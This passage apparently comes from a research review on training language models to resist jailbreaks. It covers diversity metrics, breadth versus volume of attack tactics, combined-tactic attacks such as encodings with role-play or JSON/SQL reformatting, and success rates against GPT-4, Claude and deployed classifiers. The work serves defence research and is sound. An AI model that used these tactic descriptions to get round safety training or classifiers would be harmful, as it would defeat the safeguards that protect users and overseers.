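N-gram diversity measures how rarely the answers repeat four-word sequences. Deshpande and colleagues conclude that diversity helps to predict a detector's performance, but the evidence is modest. Adding diversity raised all four correlations, but the increases were tiny for hallucination and sycophancy. With 28 detectors, a correlation of 0.43 has a 95 percent confidence interval of about 0.07 to 0.69. Coherence alone was a much better predictor for three of the four faults, although its correlation with performance on sycophancy had the wrong sign.

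The study reports no correlation for diversity by itself, and its design would make one hard to interpret. Stronger steering generally made the answers show the fault more clearly but also made them less coherent and less varied, so the effects of the three scores are hard to separate. The negative correlations for success probably mean that strong steering damaged the data in other ways. All the diversity measures were surface measures, and the test answers came from the same datasets as the original training answers, so the study doesn't test whether variety helps a detector recognise a new kind of fault.

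### Measuring diversity by gradients

The best example of the design comes from general fine-tuning. In *Prismatic Synthesis*, Jung, Han and colleagues (2025) drew 300 training sets from large pools of synthetic problems in mathematics and natural language inference (deciding whether one sentence follows from another). They varied the sets' diversity and held their size fixed within each comparison. For each task, they trained the same base model on each of that task's sets and tested the resulting models on seven new benchmarks.

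Their own measure, G-Vendi, uses gradients. An example's gradient gives the direction in which training on it would change the model's weights. For a small training step on example z, the improvement on another example z′ is roughly proportional to the dot product

∇ℓ(z) · ∇ℓ(z′)

where ℓ is the model's error. If two examples have the same gradient, training on one also teaches the other, and if their gradients are at right angles, it does almost nothing for the other. To measure a dataset, Jung and colleagues compute every example's gradient in a small existing model, scale it to length 1, compress it to 1,024 numbers and take the Vendi score of the results. They don't need to train a model on the dataset first.

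The table shows rank correlations between each measure and performance on the new benchmarks.

| Measure | Mathematics | Language inference |
|---|---|---|
| G-Vendi | 0.90 | 0.89 |
| Variety of reasoning skills, listed by language models | 0.81 | not tested |
| Vendi score of embeddings | 0.75 | 0.84 |
| Mean embedding distance | 0.75 | 0.81 |
| Variety of two-word sequences | 0.74 | 0.66 |

Almost every measure of diversity predicted performance here, and G-Vendi predicted it best. In mathematics, the list of reasoning skills, which is the closest counterpart to a list of tactics, predicted performance better than the surface measures but not better than G-Vendi. All the correlations were weaker on test problems like those in the training data, as one would expect if variety mainly helps with unfamiliar problems.

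In a second experiment, Jung and colleagues generated one set of mathematics problems from 10,000 seed problems and 100 personas, and another from 100 seed problems and 10,000 personas. The first set had more varied reasoning, and the second had more varied topics and phrasing. With 10,000 training examples each, the first set gave much better results on the new benchmarks (54.77 against 38.15). Its G-Vendi score was also higher (63.2 against 51.9), but its Vendi score computed from embeddings was lower (22.0 against 24.5), which put the two sets in the wrong order. AutoRed's persona-based jailbreaks may resemble the second set.

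Jung and colleagues tested G-Vendi only on mathematics and language inference, with small models, so how well it works for attack mixes is unknown. One possible problem is that the gradient depends on the target answer as well as the prompt. A mathematics dataset has a different solution for each problem, but a refusal dataset may repeat much the same answer thousands of times, so the gradients could look alike even for very different tactics. Adding harmless lookalikes would make the answers more varied, which might raise the score even if the attacks covered no more tactics.

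The same design would be practical for jailbreaks. A researcher could draw 30 or more sets of 2,000 examples from WildJailbreak, varying the number of tactics while keeping the requests and the share of harmless prompts the same. Sets of that size had a large effect in Jiang and colleagues' experiments, so each training run would need little compute. The researcher could then compare how well G-Vendi, the Explainability Score, cluster counts and embedding measures predict the same models' robustness to attacks whose tactics were in none of the sets.

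Zhou and colleagues already have part of the necessary data. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on many subsets of their ten jailbreak categories and measured the resulting robustness, in order to give each category a Shapley value, its average contribution over all the orders in which a developer could add the categories. If either of two categories alone cuts the ASR by 30 points, and both together also cut it by 30, each gets a value of 15, because whichever is added second contributes nothing further. A measure of tactic coverage should rise little when that second category is added. Checking this across the trained subsets would directly test the measure, provided that the subsets have equal numbers of examples.

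## More kinds of attack or more examples of each

A mix with more tactics usually has more examples too, so comparing two published datasets rarely shows whether the extra tactics helped. Separating the two effects requires training sets that vary the number of tactics and the number of examples per tactic independently. Few published experiments come close to this, and the closest one found that the number of examples mattered more than the number of tactics.

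### A grid that separates breadth from volume

The cells of this grid give the total number of examples in each training set:

| Tactics | 5 examples each | 25 examples each | 125 examples each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 40 | 200 | 1,000 |
| 40 | 200 | 1,000 | 5,000 |
| 200 | 1,000 | 5,000 | 25,000 |

Moving along a row adds examples without adding tactics, while moving down a column adds both. Only a diagonal comparison, such as the one between the three sets of 1,000, shows the effect of adding tactics while the total number of examples stays fixed.

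The researcher trains the same model on every set and keeps the harmful requests and the share of harmless lookalikes the same. The set with 200 tactics should therefore spread its five examples per tactic over the same 125 requests that the set with eight tactics uses. If the model sees every example once, it trains for 625 times as many steps on the largest set as on the smallest. If the researcher repeats the small sets to make the steps equal, the model may memorise them. Sets on the same diagonal avoid this problem because they need the same number of repeats.

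A set of eight training tactics might happen to include one that closely resembles a test attack, so the researcher should draw several random sets of eight and train on each. The test should also include attacks at every level of novelty, because the best training mix may depend on how new the attack is. Many examples of each tactic will probably help most against new wordings, while training on more tactics will probably help most against tactics the model hasn't seen.

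The next table shows how an incomplete grid can mislead. All its figures are invented.

| Training set | Total examples | ASR on new tactics if only volume matters | ASR on new tactics if breadth matters most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 tactics, 25 examples each | 200 | 40% | 40% |
| 40 tactics, 25 examples each | 1,000 | 20% | 20% |
| 8 tactics, 125 examples each | 1,000 | 20% | 38% |

A team that trained on only the first two sets would see the ASR halve and might attribute this to the 32 extra tactics. But the ASR would also halve if the tactics made no difference, so the team needs the third set to tell the two cases apart.

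Much of the material for a real grid already exists. In *The Art of the Jailbreak* (2026), Hossain and colleagues applied 912 strategies to the same 125 requests, so a researcher could fill every cell above and keep about 700 strategies for testing. The researcher would first have to merge near-duplicate strategies, or many "new" strategies in the test would be ones from training under other names. The researcher would also have to write disguised harmless prompts.

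### Varying the number of attack styles

Garcia-Gasulla, Tormos and colleagues (2025) came closest to this design in *Efficient Safety Retrofitting Against Jailbreaking for LLMs*. They rewrote 2,949 harmful requests in 20 attack styles, such as the past tense and nested fiction, and split the styles and topics between training and testing. They ran the training prompts on two Llama 3.1 models and two Qwen 2.5 models and kept the prompts that got harmful answers. They used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of answers to make the better one more likely relative to the worse one. The better answer was a safe response from an unrelated model, and the worse one was the harmful answer from the model being trained.

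Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues varied the number of attack styles from 1 to 12 and the number of harmful topics from 1 to 6, at several training-set sizes. They tested the models on nine other styles and three other topics. More variety lowered the attack success rate (ASR) in some comparisons, but not significantly. Adding more examples had a stronger effect. Training on all the available examples lowered the ASR by 10 to 30 percentage points, and for three of the four models, most of the improvement came from the first 2,000 examples. They conclude that variety helps "but is not fundamental".

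This is real evidence against the view that a model needs many tactics to resist unfamiliar ones. However, the researchers applied each style only once to each request, so a larger set in the same style necessarily covered more requests. Some of the benefit of volume may therefore come from a wider range of harmful requests. One style could also supply at most 2,949 examples, so the experiment could not test a single style with 5,000 examples.

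The range of styles was narrow as well. Twelve styles is far fewer than the 5,688 clusters of tactics that Jiang and colleagues mined from chat logs, and some test styles were closely related to training styles. ReNeLLM, for instance, supplied two training styles and one test style. Another possible reason for the result is that all four models had already learned to refuse. If DPO mainly made them readier to refuse whatever they already recognised as harmful, they wouldn't need to see many attack styles. The 70B Llama model did become much readier to refuse. With nearly 4,000 examples, it refused more than 20 percent of harmless prompts that sound toxic, so part of its gain from additional examples may be over-refusal. The other three models' refusal rates stayed fairly stable across these dataset sizes.

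In TRIDENT's small comparison, by contrast, the set with varied tactics produced the safest model. Cao and colleagues also saw better resistance to unseen attacks after adding three attack methods to WildJailbreak prompts, but their broader set was larger. The comparisons that come close to a fixed budget therefore give one null result and one small positive result.

A study of detectors suggests one way to reconcile these findings. *Single-pass Detection of Jailbreaking Input in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a detector that could recognise PAP attacks after training on PAIR attacks alone, and a relative of GCG after training on GCG alone. Detection depended on whether the training data contained an attack from the same group as the test attack, not that exact attack. If the same is true of refusal training, going from one style to twelve helps only when it adds a group that the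 test also uses. The number of styles would then be a poor measure of breadth, and a study could easily find no effect from adding styles that belong to groups already in the mix.

### Varying the examples within a tactic

*Rapid Response* (2024), by Peng, Michael and colleagues, instead keeps the number of tactics fixed and varies how many different examples of each the defence learns from. The study simulates a developer who has seen one or a few successful jailbreaks of a new kind and wants to block the rest.

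The researchers used six attack methods, including PAIR, ReNeLLM and requests written in cipher. For each observed jailbreak, a language model summarises how the prompt works and then writes a new prompt that applies the same approach to a different harmful request. With up to 1,000 attempts per method, one example can become a large training set. They used these sets to update five defences, none of which retrains the target model. Four screen the prompt before the target model reads it, and the fifth adds text to the prompt.

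The "in-distribution" test applies the same methods to new requests. The harder "out-of-distribution" test alters each method, for example by using Morse code instead of a Caesar cipher or by adding misspellings to PAIR prompts. These changes produce new wordings and some new combinations, but no entirely new tactic.

| Defence | How it uses the examples | In-distribution result | Out-of-distribution result |
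|---|---|---|---|
| Guard Fine-tuning | Fine-tunes a model that screens prompts | ASR down 99.6% after one example per method | ASR down 93.6% after one example per method |
| Regex | Writes text patterns and blocks prompts that match | ASR down more than 15-fold after one example per method | Much weaker than in-distribution |
| Embedding | Trains a simple classifier on prompt embeddings | Improves with more observed examples | Much weaker than in-distribution |
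| Guard Few-shot | Shows the screening model the five most similar examples | Improves with more observed examples | Holds up better than Regex and Embedding |
| Defense Prompt | Adds a protective text to the user's prompt | Improves with more observed examples | Sometimes better than in-distribution |

The percentages are relative reductions, averaged over three target models. Guard Fine-tuning therefore left 0.4 percent of the original attack success on the familiar versions and 6.4 percent on the altered ones, 16 times as much. Altering an attack weakens text patterns more because they match particular strings, which an attacker can change without changing the tactic.

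In the most useful experiment here, an ablation, Peng and colleagues started with one observed jailbreak per method and raised the number of attempts per method from 0 to 1,000. With fewer than 1,000 attempts, they repeated the data until the set was as large as the 1,000-attempt set, so at zero attempts the screening model trained on about 1,000 copies of each observed jailbreak. The number of methods and the number of training steps also stayed the same.

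Averaged over both tests, the ASR with Guard Fine-tuning fell from 12 percent with no variants to about 1.3 percent with the most. The ASRs with Regex and Embedding roughly halved. Defense Prompt started with a lower ASR than Guard Fine-tuning and Regex but hardly improved, and ended with a higher ASR than Guard Fine-tuning. Using a more capable model to write the variants also helped Guard Fine-tuning, whose ASR was about 40 percent lower with the strongest model than with the weakest. The other defences gained little from a more capable model.

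This comparison runs along one row of the grid, with training steps held fixed. It shows that a screening model learns much more from different examples of a tactic than from copies of the same few. This supports adding more examples of each tactic, as long as they differ, but doesn't show whether adding more tactics would help. The varied examples also covered many harmful requests, while the repeated ones covered only a few, so the benefit could come from new topics as much as from new wordings. The result also may not apply to models trained to refuse attacks, since the screening model was trained to detect them.

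Later systems use similar loops. *Scalable Defense against In-the-wild Jailbreaking Attacks with Safety Context Retrieval* (2025), like Guard Few-shot, finds stored examples relevant to an attack and places them in the model's context. Even a few examples significantly lowered the ASR. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (2026) describes a small screening model in production that went through six rounds of updates, and its experiments cover three new jailbreak techniques and three new categories of harm. This suggests that the approach is practical outside a benchmark. But each new kind of attack also adds new examples, so a record of successive updates can't separate the effect of more kinds of attack from the effect of more examples.

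### Varying the harmful answers

Developers can also vary the answers that a model learns to avoid. In *Exposing Long-Tail Safety Failures in Large Language Models*, Hajra, Nandi and Chakraborty (2026) gave models harmful requests without any jailbreak tactic and sampled 64 answers to each. Safety training makes harmful answers unlikely but not impossible, so a large enough sample may contain some.

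Most of the 64 answers would otherwise be near-identical refusals, so the researchers designed a sampler that looks for varied answers. It generates 1,024 short partial answers and selects 256 of them, favouring sets that are likely under the model and far apart on average in embedding space. It extends these, selects 64 in the same way and completes them. This takes much less computation than writing out all 1,024 answers.

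The researchers then fine-tuned a model with reinforcement learning, using harmful answers as negative examples and refusals as positive ones. They compared their sampler with ordinary independent sampling and with diverse beam search, which builds several answers in parallel and penalises overlap in their wording. In the final test, an attack counted as successful if any of 64 independent answers was harmful.

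| Source of the harmful answers | ASR after fine-tuning |
|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 75% |
| Independent sampling | 36% |
| Diverse beam search | 41% |
| New diverse sampler | 24% |

Hajra and colleagues credit the better result to a wider variety of failures. Each method generated 64 answers per request, but only the harmful ones became negative examples, and the researchers do not report that each method produced the same number of those. Their sampler usually finds more harmful answers. On Qwen2.5-7B with the AdvBench requests, it found at least one for 97 percent of requests, compared with 75 percent for independent sampling and 88 percent for diverse beam search. If the fine-tuning used a similar setting, the training sets differed in size and in the requests they covered.

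Diverse beam search offers weak evidence that volume isn't the whole explanation. It covered more requests than independent sampling in that setting, yet training on its answers gave a slightly worse result, and its harmful answers were more alike. But the gap between 36 and 41 percent could easily be chance. Even the gap between 24 and 36 percent has a 95 percent confidence interval of about −1 to 25 points if the test used 100 requests, as the other experiments did.

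Because the requests had no disguise, the experiment varied the responses rather than the attack tactics. It gives no direct evidence about the breadth of an attack mix, but suggests that a developer who trains on a model's own harmful answers, as Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues did, should consider the variety of those answers as well as the variety of the attacks that produced them.

### When more examples should still help

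Adding more examples has diminishing returns. The WildJailbreak curve showed no clear improvement on DAN beyond 40,000 examples, and PISmith's larger collection of successful attacks gave no clear advantage over RL-Hammer's. Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues also point out that the number of fundamentally different harmful requests is limited, so a growing dataset eventually fills up with variations on old ones. More examples should still help in some situations.

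In the simplest case, collecting more jailbreaks from chat logs also adds breadth, because a larger sample is more likely to include rare tactics. A developer who already knows a rare tactic can add it more easily by generating examples of it, as in *Rapid Response*, so collecting more jailbreaks adds breadth mainly by finding tactics that nobody has identified yet.

Mislabelling is another reason to include several examples of each tactic. If 20 percent of labels are wrong at random and a model learns the majority label for each tactic, it learns the wrong label 20 percent of the time from one example, about 6 percent of the time from five, and almost never from 25. Real training is more complicated, but the calculation suggests that a few examples per tactic prevent most of these errors and that hundreds are unnecessary for this purpose.

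More examples don't help if the examples have systematic errors. One of the published variants in *Rapid Response* was meant to be a request for a bomb made from household items but became a request for a device to warn the community in an emergency. If the model that writes the variants often loses the harmful intent of a particular tactic, generating more of them trains the filter more strongly to block harmless requests. Automatic judges can make the same kind of error. Llama Guard 3's labels matched those of human raters on about 78 percent of the answers that Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues checked. The raters agreed with each other slightly less often than that, so many of these cases are probably ambiguous.

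The case for giving larger models more examples is less clear. A larger model can learn finer distinctions, which might let it keep improving after a small model has stopped, but larger models also tend to need fewer examples to learn a pattern. In the experiment by Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues, only the 7B Qwen model, the smallest of the four, kept improving steadily with more data. Model family mattered more than size. After 1,000 examples, the 8B Llama model was already safer than the 72B Qwen model. A developer would therefore do better to measure how their own model's safety changes with more examples than to choose the number of examples based on the model's size.

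## Whether training on single tactics protects against their combinations

Experiments on breadth usually count tactics one at a time, but an attacker can combine several in one prompt. Forty tactics form 780 pairs and 9,880 triples. If resistance to single tactics carries over to their combinations, the attack mix only has to cover the individual tactics. Otherwise, the model would have to learn each combination separately, and no mix could cover them all.

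### Combined attacks on GPT-4 and Claude v1.3

In 2023, Wei and colleagues extended their combination of three simple tactics, first with one that restricts the style of the answer, then with others that dictate its content and format. They tested the longer combinations on their original 32 requests and on 317 new ones, which neither model would answer when asked plainly. The table gives success rates in percent.

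| Attack | GPT-4, 32 requests | Claude v1.3, 32 requests | GPT-4, 317 requests | Claude v1.3, 317 requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three tactics | 56 | 66 | not tested | not tested |
| With a style restriction | 69 | 84 | 86 | 89 |
| With content and format demands too | 94 | 81 | 93 | 87 |

The last tactics added to the combinations made them more effective against GPT-4 but not against Claude. The combinations failed on the weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo, apparently because it couldn't understand them.

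A combination of tactics may succeed more often than each tactic alone simply because the tactics work on different requests. On Claude, the three simple tactics worked on 0, 5 and 12 of the 32 requests, so an attacker trying them one after another would have succeeded on at most 17. The combination succeeded on 21, including at least four requests on which every separate tactic failed. On GPT-4, the separate tactics worked on 7, 8 and 11 requests and the combination on 18, so trying the tactics separately might have worked just as well.

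Both explanations in *Jailbroken* give reasons to worry about combinations. If jailbreaks work because safety training covers too narrow a range of text (mismatched generalization), a request that is both encoded and subject to odd formatting rules is further outside that range than a request with only one of these features. If they work because helpfulness conflicts with safety (competing objectives), each extra tactic can add to the pressure to comply.

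A hypothetical example shows how training on single tactics could fail to protect against their combinations. Suppose a model refuses whenever its tendency to refuse is greater than the total pressure from the tactics in the prompt. Two tactics exert pressures of 3 and 4. Training that raises the tendency to refuse to 5 stops each tactic alone, but the pair exerts 7 and succeeds. If training instead teaches the model to recognize the tactics, so that each exerts only 0.5, the pair exerts 1 and fails. Both models refuse when either tactic is used alone, so tests on single tactics can't distinguish them.

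*What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?* (2024) provides some evidence of a similar graded effect inside models. It examined the change that safety training makes to a model's weights. As jailbreaks got stronger, the effect of this change on them became more like its effect on safe prompts. That fits the idea of increasing pressure, but it doesn't show what happens after training on individual tactics.

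Wei and colleagues didn't control how GPT-4 or Claude was trained, so their results don't show this either. A tactic that failed on its own may have failed because the model had been trained against it or because the tactic was weak to begin with.

### Counting the combinations in WildJailbreak

Results from WildJailbreak suggest that models don't need to learn combinations of tactics one by one. The dataset's 5,688 clusters of tactics can form about 16.2 million pairs and 30.7 billion triples. A prompt with seven tactics contains 21 pairs and 35 triples, so the 82,728 adversarial harmful prompts can contain at most 1.74 million different pairs (11 percent of the total) and 2.9 million triples (0.01 percent). Yet only 1.7 percent of new attacks from the same generator succeeded against the model trained on all four parts of WildJailbreak, so it must have resisted many combinations that were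 not in its training data.

This argument fails for pairs, because the tactics in these prompts came from only 500 of the clusters, which form 124,750 pairs. If the number of tactics per prompt is spread evenly from two to seven, the prompts contain about 770,000 pairs, or an average of about six occurrences of each possible pair, so the model had probably seen nearly all of them.

The argument still works for larger combinations. The 500 clusters form 20.7 million triples, and on the same assumption the training prompts contain about 5 percent of these and about 0.03 percent of the possible sets of four. The test prompts use one to five tactics each. If each count is equally common, 60 percent of the prompts combine three or more tactics, mostly in combinations that are new to the model. Even if every successful attack came from this group, attacks in the group would succeed less than 3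 percent of the time.

These are estimates, because the attacker models could ignore some of the tactics they were given and add others. *The Art of the Jailbreak* used a fine-tuned model to list the tactics in finished WildJailbreak prompts, and one could use those lists to count the combinations the prompts actually contain.

### Redundant tactics and shared style

Many "new" combinations may repeat combinations from training under different names. Zymet and colleagues clustered the successful tactics from one of their experiments into nine families. These form only 36 pairs and 84 triples, and WildJailbreak probably contains each of them many times. If a model only needs to recognise the family, the low success rate is weak evidence of how it handles combinations missing from training.

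Tactics are probably not that redundant, though. *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?* (2024) trained probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal activations, to predict whether a jailbreak would succeed, holding out one of ten attack methods at a time. On the held-out method, the probes typically averaged below 70 percent accuracy and often did worse than guessing. They transferred better only on a Mistral model without safety training. Different attacks therefore seem to work through partly different features of the prompt. A model trained to refuse might still generalize better than a probe.

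The other weakness is that the same generator wrote the training and test prompts. The disguised harmless prompts kept the model from refusing prompts for the generator's style alone, but the generator may still turn any mixture of tactics into similar stories, so that prompts combining five tactics resemble the training prompts as closely as those combining two.

The DAN templates are a useful check because people wrote them and they combine more than six tactics each on average. Training on WildJailbreak also protected against these templates, though less well than against WildJailbreak's own attacks, so resistance to combined tactics extends beyond the style of the generated attacks.

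Jiang and colleagues sampled at least two tactics for every adversarial training prompt, so their results concern transfer from some combinations to others. They don't show whether training on single tactics is enough to protect against combinations.

### An experiment that would settle it

A direct test would train copies of one model on single tactics or on combinations, then attack them all with combinations that none had seen. With 40 tactics and 7,800 harmful prompts per training set, the sets could be:

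- **Single tactics:** 195 prompts for each of the 40 tactics.
- **Pairs:** 20 prompts for each of 390 pairs, leaving the other 390 pairs for testing.
- **A mixture:** half of the prompts from each of the other two sets.

All three sets should use the same harmful requests and include harmless prompts disguised in the same ways. The test would use new requests with single tactics, the 390 held-out pairs, and triples. It should also include harmless requests disguised with pairs, to measure over-refusal.

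The set of pairs and the set of single tactics contain the same number of prompts, but each tactic appears 390 times in the first and only 195 times in the second, because a prompt with two tactics gives the model practice with both. The researcher should therefore also train on a set of 3,900 pair prompts, in which each tactic appears 195 times.

The success rate of pairs should also be compared with the rate expected if the two tactics' effects are independent. If the tactics succeed with probabilities a and b, the chance that at least one succeeds is then 1 − (1 − a)(1 − b), or about 6 percent when both are 3 percent. If about 6 percent of pairs succeed against a model trained on single tactics, there is no sign that combinations need training of their own. If 30 percent succeed, and training on other pairs lowers the rate to 6 percent, the mix should include combinations, but it doesn't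 need every one. If the rate stays at 30 percent even after training on other pairs, the model may have to learn each pair separately.

No published study seems to have run this experiment on a language model.

### Uncontrolled evidence from language models

*StructTransform* (Yoosuf, Ali and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to testing this. It rewrote harmful requests in data formats such as JSON or query languages such as SQL, then combined these formats with an encoding and a role-play. It used 159 HarmBench requests and allowed up to ten attempts at each. The table shows some of the success rates on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, in percent.

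| Format | Format alone | With encoding and role-play |
|---|---|---|
| JSON | 17.0 | 93.7 |
| XML | 14.5 | 67.3 |
| YAML | 12.6 | 39.0 |
| SQL | 88.7 | 96.9 |
| Sylph | 9.4 | 48.4 |
| Symlogix | 23.3 | 61.6 |

Yoosuf and colleagues suggest that JSON did poorly as an attack on its own because it appears in existing jailbreak datasets. On this reading, Claude had learned to resist JSON and the other tactics separately but not together. They conclude that resisting combinations may require additional training.

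The last two rows make this reading doubtful. Language models invented Sylph and Symlogix for the study, so Claude can't have trained on attacks written in them. But it resisted most attacks that used Sylph alone and, as with JSON, became much more vulnerable when the other tactics were added. So a low success rate for a single tactic is poor evidence that a model trained against it, and the large increase for JSON may have nothing to do with how Claude was trained.

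The comparison also lacks a control. Yoosuf and colleagues tested the encoding and role-play without a data format only on Llama 3.2 90B. On that model, the encoding alone succeeded on 5.4 percent of requests, role-play alone on 17.5 percent, and the two together on 36 percent, more than the sum of the separate rates. With the encoding alone, the model often decoded the request but didn't answer it. Role-play may have given the model a reason to answer, in which case the two tactics solved different problems for the attacker. Training on single tactics might not prepare a model for that, since an encoding that fails alone may still work when combined with another tactic.

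*Compositional Jailbreaking* (Bugnot, Choi and colleagues, 2026) found that few combinations of two simple tactics were successful. The study tested all 132 ordered pairs of 12 tactics on 520 harmful requests. A language model rewrote each request with one tactic, then rewrote the result with the second. A pair counted as successful if both tactics were still recognisable in enough of the final prompts and if those prompts worked more often than either tactic alone. Only 5 to 14 percent of the pairs succeeded, depending on the target model, and no pair succeeded on all three models.

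These percentages somewhat understate how often combining tactics helps. Bugnot and colleagues excluded about half of the pairs because too few prompts kept both tactics, so the successful pairs make up roughly 10 to 28 percent of those they could compare. Many failures also came from rewriting problems that a careful attacker could avoid. For example, if the first tactic scrambled the letters, the second rewrite usually lost one of the two tactics.

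But they counted even the smallest increase as an improvement, and they compared the prompts that kept both tactics with all the prompts for each single tactic. Some pairs may therefore have succeeded by chance or because their requests were easier. The three targets were DeepSeek's chat model, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 Turbo, and newer models may behave differently.

Given these results, a low average ASR on random pairs would be weak evidence of protection, because the few strong pairs matter most and they differ between models. The experiment described above should include enough pairs that succeed more often than either tactic alone on the original model. Otherwise, training on single tactics could look sufficient just because most of the test attacks were weak.

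### The same question in image classifiers

*A Closer Look at Robustness to L-infinity and Spatial Perturbations* (Rowe, Thérien and colleagues, 2022) reports a controlled version of this experiment on image classifiers. One attack adds noise that changes each pixel by at most a small amount, and the other rotates and shifts the image slightly. Neither changes what the image shows. The composed attack rotates and shifts the image, then adds noise.

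They trained the classifiers to minimise

L(f(x), y) + β · max L(f(x), f(x′))

where x is the original image, y its correct label and f the classifier. The first term rewards correct answers. The second penalises the classifier for changing its output on x′, the most damaging altered image that the training search finds. The classifiers differed in which alterations this search allowed. Each training step used one altered version of an image, so adding combinations to the mix did not add examples.

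The table shows the percentage of images classified correctly under attack, with β set to 6. The images come from CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs. Higher is better here.

| Trained on | Noise | Movement | Worse of the two | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | 53.0 | 18.5 | 10.6 | 3.5 |
| Movement | 0.0 | 82.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Worse of the two for each image | 50.7 | 77.4 | 49.9 | 14.3 |
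| Both together | 39.8 | 68.0 | 38.6 | 19.4 |
| Noise, movement or both, at random | 49.5 | 76.0 | 49.2 | 35.3 |

The third classifier trained on both kinds of change but never on the two together. It was 49.9 percent accurate when the attacker could use either one and 14.3 percent accurate when the attacker combined them. Without an attack, it was 84.7 percent accurate. Noise alone cut accuracy to 60 percent of that level, and movement alone cut it to 91 percent. Combining them would lower accuracy even if their effects were independent, but only to about 46 percent.

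Adding combinations to the training mix raised accuracy against them to 35.3 percent and barely lowered accuracy on the single changes. Training only on combinations gave lower accuracy on every attack in the table than training on both.

On MNIST, an easier set of handwritten digits, the classifier trained on noise and movement one at a time was 92.5 percent accurate against noise and 95.0 percent against movement, but only 44.5 percent against both together. Weakness against noise alone therefore doesn't explain the low accuracy on combinations. Adding combinations to the training raised that accuracy to 61.7 percent.

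Rowe and colleagues also proved that, in a simplified setting, no linear classifier (one that takes a weighted sum of the features) can do better than guessing against noise and movement together. Each input in this setting has one reliable feature and many weak ones that are useful only together. Noise can make the weak features misleading, so a defence against noise relies on the reliable feature. Movement changes where the reliable feature is, so a defence against movement spreads its reliance over all the features, which conflicts with the defence against noise. The proof doesn't apply to deeper networks, but it shows how defences that work against each attack alone can fail against the combination.

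The analogy with jailbreaks is only partial. In both cases, the defender trains on separate disguises and the attacker combines them. But Rowe and colleagues' attacker could see inside the classifier and adjust the noise to it, which makes the test much harder than one with a fixed set of prompts. A language model can also safely refuse any suspicious prompt, though it will then refuse some harmless ones, while an image classifier always has to choose a label. And jailbreak tactics often interfere with each other when combined, whereas combined image changes both keep their full strength.

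The number of tactics may matter even more. With only two kinds of change, a classifier can learn a separate defence for each. A language model trained on hundreds of tactics applied to the same underlying requests may be more likely to learn to ignore disguises in general. The image results therefore show that resistance to single attacks needn't carry over to their combination, but they don't show how well it would carry over after training on a broad attack mix.

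### What attackers combine in practice

People attacking chatbots favour some combinations of tactics over others. In the conversations that *Guarding the Guardrails* (2025) analyses, role-play was the most common component of combined attacks. It appeared 331 times, and in 240 of those cases the attacker had the model play an imaginary AI. A developer could therefore cover a large share of the combinations used in practice by pairing role-play with other tactics in training, although attackers could then switch to other attacks.

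Experts often build more elaborate combinations. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) catalogues 28 jailbreaks, most of them from Anthropic's bug-bounty programme or professional testers. It classifies 17 as using at least two mechanisms, such as a cipher with a persona, and five as using three.

The strongest attack in the catalogue isn't a stack, though. It uses only a machine-optimised string of text placed before the request, and it evaded Anthropic's deployed classifiers 92 to 100 percent of the time. Most of the other attacks, including most of the stacks, almost never got through. (These classifiers are separate models that screen conversations, so the results don't show how well the Claude models themselves would refuse.)

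Complexity also has a drawback for the attacker. When Zhu and colleagues applied the jailbreaks to harmless biology questions, those that added more text generally made the model's answers less accurate. But this drawback is shrinking as models improve. On average, Claude Haiku 4.5 lost 33.1 percent of its accuracy when jailbroken, while the more capable Opus 4.6 lost 7.7 percent at its highest reasoning setting. GPT-3.5 Turbo's inability to follow Wei and colleagues' combinations seems to have protected it from them, and more capable models are losing that protection.

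## What a broader mix costs

Rowe and colleagues added combined attacks to their image classifiers' training with almost no loss of accuracy on the single attacks. Other experiments on image classifiers found a clearer trade-off, in which a model trained against several attacks was less robust to each one than a model trained against that attack alone. Developers of language models may face the same trade-off, and they also have to divide a limited training budget among more kinds of attack.

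### The trade-off in image classifiers

Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, trained classifiers against several kinds of small image change at once. They used two training objectives. Let Sᵢ be the set of changes that attack i can make to an image x with the correct label y, and let L be the error of the classifier f. With n attacks, the quantity to minimise for each image is

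Average: (1/n) Σᵢ max L(f(x + r), y), with r in Sᵢ

Worst case: maxᵢ max L(f(x + r), y), with r in Sᵢ

Both the average and worst-case objectives start with a search for the most damaging change r of each kind. Training on the average objective then uses all of these changes, while training on the worst-case objective uses only the one that causes the largest error. Suppose one classifier has errors of 0.1 and 0.5 against two attacks, and another has an error of 0.35 against both. The first classifier is better on the average objective (0.30 against 0.35), but the second is better on the worst-case objective (0.35 against 0.5).

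The table shows the percentage of images classified correctly by classifiers trained on the worst-case objective and by specialised ones. Dense noise and movement are the same kinds of change as in Rowe and colleagues' experiment, while sparse noise can change a few pixels a lot. The third column gives the lower of the two specialists' accuracies, each measured against its own attack. In the last column, the attacker picks the more damaging attack for each image.

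| Images | Attacks | Weaker specialist | Shared model |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Dense noise, movement | 91.4 | 83.8 |
| CIFAR-10 | Dense noise, movement | 71.0 | 65.7 |
| CIFAR-10 | Dense noise, sparse noise | 66.2 | 61.1 |

The shared models lost 5 to 8 percentage points. Part of this loss may not come from conflict, because two specialists can fail on different images, and then even a perfect combination of them would score below the weaker one. Average accuracy across the attacks avoids this problem, and the shared models still lost about 5 points on it. The choice of objective mattered less. Against dense and sparse noise on CIFAR-10, the classifier trained on the average objective scored 59.4 percent, compared with 61.1 percent for the one trained on the worst-case objective.

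Tramèr and Boneh also proved that the conflict can be unavoidable. In a simplified setting like the one Rowe and colleagues later used, no classifier can average better than guessing against dense and sparse noise, even when the attacker uses only one at a time. The conflict is less extreme for real images. In CIFAR-10, moving an image leaves black pixels at its edges. A system could remove the loss in average accuracy by checking for these pixels and passing the image to the right specialist. Training didn't produce such a system, so at least some of the loss came from the training method.

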